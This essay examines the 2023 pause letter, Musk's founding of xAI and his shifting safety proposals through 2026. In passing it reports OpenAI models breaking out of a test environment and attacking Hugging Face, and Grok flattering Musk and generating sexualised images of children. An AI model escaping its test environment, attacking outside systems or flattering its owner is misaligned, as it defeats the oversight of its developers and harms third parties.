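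This was workable, but FLI gave no number, and OpenAI had not published how much computation it had used to train GPT-4. FLI had to rely on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, of about eight times the computation of the next largest model and roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. A rival lab could not have known the exact limit unless OpenAI disclosed the figure. A fixed limit would also have become less reliable over time, as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Altman's criticism was therefore fair, although his own company held some of the missing information.

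Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that the letter concentrated on speculative future risks and drew attention away from harm that AI was already causing. FLI answered that people could work on both. It said its concerns about present harms included discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that it had supported the European Union's proposed AI law. The letter's footnotes also cite work on such harms, including a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

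FLI's record shows that it did not ignore present harms, but Narayanan's criticism applies better to the pause itself. Stopping the training of larger models would have left every existing system in use, with whatever bias or errors it had. Auditing and liability could have helped with these problems without a pause. The case for the pause depended mainly on how dangerous the next generation of models would be, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

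### What followed

No pause took place. On 30 May 2023, FLI wrote in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified.

By September, when the six-month pause would have ended, FLI could point to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European law, which it listed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It did not show how much of this was due to the letter, which had appeared when ChatGPT was already drawing attention to AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was unimpressed and said, "No new laws have passed." Tallinn, who had supported it to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, thought the response remarkable. By that measure the letter did rather well, although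 the labs ignored its main request.

FLI now asked for lasting rules instead of another six-month halt. It wanted companies to register large accumulations of computing power, and to prove that powerful systems were safe, secure and ethical to get a licence before deploying them. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that leaders needed the legal and technical ability to stop development when it became dangerous.

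The Future of Life Institute's next major call for a halt, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, had no time limit. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities across almost all fields. The statement called for governments to prohibit its development until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This limit isn't tied to one company's product, and it would allow developers to keep improving AI short of superintelligence. But regulators would still have to decide which training runs might lead to superintelligence, which is harder than judging whether a model had used more computation than GPT-4. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

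Companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and there is still no agreement to carry out the proposed halt. In March 2026 FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in which a coalition called for AI that strengthens people's abilities and communities instead of replacing humans in more and more roles. That September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race towards superintelligence. FLI welcomed their appeals for pacing and coordination, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

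## Did Musk's actions fit his call for a pause?

Musk had already registered an AI company when he signed the pause letter, and he announced a rival to ChatGPT less than a week after the BBC interview. This raises the suspicion that he wanted OpenAI and Google to stop while he caught up. He has since said instead that he feared the technology, expected nobody to stop, and decided to join in.

### The order of events

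Public records and press reports fix the main dates in 2023:

- 9 March: Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada. The state's records list him as director and his longtime adviser Jared Birchall as secretary, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023).
- 22 March: the date on the pause letter.
- 11 April: Business Insider reported Twitter's purchase of about 10,000 GPUs, and that evening a listener asked Musk about it after the BBC interview.
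- 13 April: Musk sat down with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson.
- 17 April: Fox broadcast the first part of that interview, in which Musk announced "TruthGPT".

The letter mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, so X.AI already existed when Musk signed it. This rules out one innocent explanation, that he turned to building AI only after the labs ignored the letter. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported soon after the BBC interview that he had been exploring the project since early that year. He had hired Igor Babuschkin from Google's DeepMind and about half a dozen other specialists, and was discussing funding with investors in SpaceX and Tesla.

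The dates do not show why he signed. Anyone can register a company cheaply, and the filing does not show when he decided to train large models. The GPU report tied the chips to Twitter, while the *Financial Times* described the AI venture as a separate company, which makes the report weaker evidence. The separation may not have mattered much, since the new company could reportedly train on Twitter's posts and use Tesla's computers. But nobody has established when Twitter ordered the chips, or that X.AI ever used them.

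Musk also did not break the letter's terms that spring, since they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and X.AI was still hiring. His answer to the listener's question about a generative AI project is more awkward for him, because the reply that Tom's Hardware quoted mentions Twitter and Tesla but not the AI company he had founded a month earlier.

### Rivalry or fear

The argument that Musk was acting out of rivalry is that a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI, and perhaps Google, while a newcomer could still hire, buy chips and train smaller models. Musk also had an old quarrel with OpenAI. When he left its board in 2018, OpenAI said his departure would avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. He later tweeted that Tesla had been competing for some of the same people, and that he disagreed with some of what OpenAI's team wanted to do. In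 the Carlson interview, he complained that OpenAI was now close to Microsoft and no longer a nonprofit.

The letter was a poor plan for catching up, though. A six-month pause gives a company with a handful of engineers little time, and Musk had no part in writing the letter.

Musk later sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. He lost in May 2026, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* called his fight with Sam Altman a losing one. The verdict is weak evidence about his motives, because he could have lost whether he sincerely believed that OpenAI had betrayed its donors or sued partly to damage a competitor.

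One reason to think Musk acted out of fear is that he had been warning about AI for years before he founded X.AI, and had paid for safety research in 2015. In June 2023 he told the VivaTech conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and that he had wanted to put his view on record. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, also quoted others who doubted that a pause would work. Sundar Pichai called the problem one of collective action and guessed that the signatories had meant to start a conversation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead.

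If Musk expected the letter to fail, he cannot have been relying on it to hold OpenAI back. But he said he expected this almost three months later, when it was clear that no lab had stopped. If he did expect the letter to have no effect, he also gave up nothing by signing it.

Musk gave a fuller account in July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that some of its staff had then left to found Anthropic, which he now considered the leader in AI. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he admitted, though he had not intended that. He said that since everything seemed to speed AI up, he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

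This plausibly describes how someone afraid of AI might end up building it. It also raises the best objection to Musk's decision, which is that he had already founded one laboratory to make AI safer, and by 2023 he thought it had gone badly wrong. He therefore needed a good reason to expect another to turn out better.

Musk could have both feared AI and wanted to compete with other developers, and either motive could have led him to sign the letter and build a lab. He could have made his fear more credible by disclosing X.AI when he signed or by promising that it would observe the pause, but he does not appear to have done either.

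### Would a curious AI spare people?

Musk expected a better result because of the kind of AI he meant to build. He told Carlson that TruthGPT would put the pursuit of truth first and try to work out "the nature of the universe". He argued that an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. He still held this view in 2026, when he told The Economist that the most important thing for AI safety was to be truth-seeking and curious. His argument seems to be that a curious AI would value whatever is interesting, including people, and would therefore preserve them.

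Part of this is sensible, because people can supervise an honest system more easily than one that tells them what they want to hear. But Musk's conclusion depends on the system being curious about the universe, which is different from being honest with people.

Curiosity does not imply kindness. Biologists are curious about mice, yet they breed, confine and dissect them. An AI that found people fascinating might want to experiment on them, or might be satisfied with a small sample of them. It might also find something else more interesting and want the land and energy that people use.

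Musk's favourite comparison weakens his argument here. He told The Economist that people would be no more likely to control a vastly smarter AI than chimpanzees would be to control people. People find chimpanzees interesting and have studied them closely for decades, but people have also experimented on them and cleared much of their forest, and chimpanzees are now endangered.

An AI could also know everything about human suffering without caring about it. Musk partly allowed for this in the same interview when he said that AI should have good values, care about humanity and want people to be happy. Most of the protection would come from those values, but they do not follow from a love of truth. A developer would have to find a way to instill them, which is the problem every AI company faces.

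xAI's chatbot, Grok, offers a test of something narrower: whether Musk's company could build a truth-seeking system at all. In July 2025, just before xAI launched Grok 4, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", as Fortune (2025) reported. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, adds that it has repeated white supremacist conspiracy theories and praised Musk to a suspicious degree. None of this tells us how a future superintelligence would behave. But Musk's case for adding another developer was that his would be better at pursuing the truth, and a chatbot that flatters its owner is not an encouraging start.

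Landymore was responding to a report in *The Information* about a meeting Musk held in August 2026 with staff of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought for $60bn. Musk reportedly told them that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else. Landymore found this absurd, since it should not matter who builds something that nobody can control.

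The argument is coherent if a developer can shape an AI's values at the start, even if it can't control the AI later. It would then matter a great deal which developer came first. SpaceX would still have to know which values to choose and how to make them last. By Landymore's account, Musk did not even argue that SpaceX was more trustworthy than its rivals.

### How dangerous Musk thinks AI is now

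In the July 2026 interview, Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. Even so, he thought the most likely outcome was "an age of amazing abundance", in which work would be optional and money would not matter.

The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk that a year earlier he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10–20%. He replied that the risk was "not zero". When she asked whether the figure still stood, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. A summary published with a transcript of a shorter version, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), says he maintained the 10–20% estimate, but he did not repeat it.

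He also played down the pause letter, describing himself as one of about 500 people who had signed it. The final total was more than 30,000. He no longer seemed to want a halt even in principle, saying that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". The Economist wrote that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

Musk's forecast had changed less than the conclusion he drew from it. At VivaTech in 2023 he had also said AI would most likely turn out well, but he saw the remaining danger as grounds for strong regulation. By July 2026 he was treating the likely benefits as a reason not to stop.

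Two months later he moved back towards caution. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk first suggested the resignation was part of a "psy op", then more or less agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Amodei feared AI systems would improve themselves faster than companies could learn to control them. He wanted more time between major advances so that developers could test each new model properly, as Wheatley (2026) explained in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, whereas the pause letter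 had asked for a halt. Altman agreed, and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access OpenAI's employees have. Musk also endorsed the call, posting "Dario is right," according to Prior (2026) in *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

Musk had some reason to change his mind. The day after he recorded the July interview, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the reported Cursor meeting, where he told staff to get there first, came after that disclosure. A company can try to get there first and still accept a limit on the pace of development that binds everyone, so the two positions are compatible. But Musk would have to press for such a limit, and a three-word post does little to promote one.

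Legum also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were using safety as a pretext to get cheaper, openly available rivals banned. That suspicion fits Musk poorly, because in July he had opposed stopping American companies from using Chinese models, and he wanted Chinese developers to take part in his own safety proposal.

### From an outside regulator to review by rivals

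In 2023 Musk consistently supported regulation. He told Carlson that he was a "big fan" of it, a few days after calling for a regulator in the BBC interview. That November he spoke with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, at the end of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Musk said regulation would be annoying but "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*). He also praised Sunak for inviting China. These remarks were easy to make, since none committed him to a particular rule.

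In August 2024, Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill, though he called it a tough call. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Musk's support is the best evidence that he meant what he said about regulation, because the law would have applied to xAI once its models were expensive enough. It would also have applied to his larger competitors, so he may also have had a commercial motive.

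By July 2026 Musk wanted AI companies to do most of the oversight themselves. He proposed that the leading labs hold a call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety. Before releasing a much more capable model, a developer would give its competitors a week or two to test it. If they found a serious danger and the developer refused to fix it, they would tell the American or Chinese government, which could restrict the release. He wanted this to start immediately, and said he had suggested it to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had just proposed creating a regulatory body.

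Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge a new model. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to find faults. As an example, he said that Amazon, rather than anyone in government, had noticed the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and called the White House. He compared review by competitors to the American film industry's system for rating its own films.

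Labs with a motive to find faults could also exaggerate them, since a delay to one company's model helps the others. Or they might go easy on one another, knowing that their own models would be next. The film comparison does not help much, because a badly rated film does not endanger people who never watch it.

A bigger problem is that a review just before release comes too late to prevent accidents during internal testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, noted that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one such test. The pause letter had asked for outside experts to audit the development of AI as well as its design, which would at least have covered the testing period.

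Musk could also have begun cooperating through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchanged information about threats. xAI was not a member. Musk's proposal did go further, because these companies did not share unreleased models.

### What xAI became

Musk told The Economist that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, but he could have stopped xAI, or at least slowed it. According to Axios, he holds 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX describes itself as a "controlled company" in its *S-1/A*, the document offering its shares to the public, and says it will rely on exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. If xAI had slowed down alone, it would have lost customers without stopping anyone else, which is a fair reason not to do it. But Musk chose to compete at full speed,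 and outside shareholders could not have forced him to.

By July 2025 xAI was promoting Grok 4 as the world's most powerful AI model, far beyond the limit in the letter he had signed. SpaceX's filings show how much it has spent since:

- The AI division lost $6.4bn in 2025 and another $2.5bn in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*.
- AI took $7.72bn of the company's $10.1bn capital spending in that quarter, or about three quarters.
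- The two Colossus data centres provide about one gigawatt of computing power between them, and SpaceX built them in 122 and 91 days, as *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reported.
- Grok's AI features had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, about a fifth of the combined total for Grok and X.

SpaceX also told investors that its next model would have "multiple trillions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which suggests that the company was not preparing to slow down.

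Outside checks of Grok's safety have found serious failures. Legum quoted a *New York Times* report on a review by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found that in early 2026 Grok had created dozens of sexualised images of children at users' request. Some showed victims already known to the police. The review was a spot check, so it cannot measure how common such images were, but a basic safeguard had clearly failed. xAI also faces numerous lawsuits over sexual images of real people. In September it again asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law restricting AI tools that create nude images of people without their consent. Musk can consistently want rules against catastrophe and object to this law, but it addressed a harm his own product had caused, and his company fought it in the same week that he was calling for AI safety.

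Meanwhile, SpaceX had become a major supplier to its rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25bn a month for computing power and became its biggest customer, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). That is $15bn a year, about four fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. In November 2026, Musk reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

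The Anthropic deal does not fit easily with either account of Musk's motives. If he were determined to hold rivals back, he would not normally rent them data centres, and if he were afraid of the technology, he would hesitate to supply the lab he considers furthest ahead. But the deal makes good commercial sense, and it gives SpaceX a reason to want its customers to keep training larger models.
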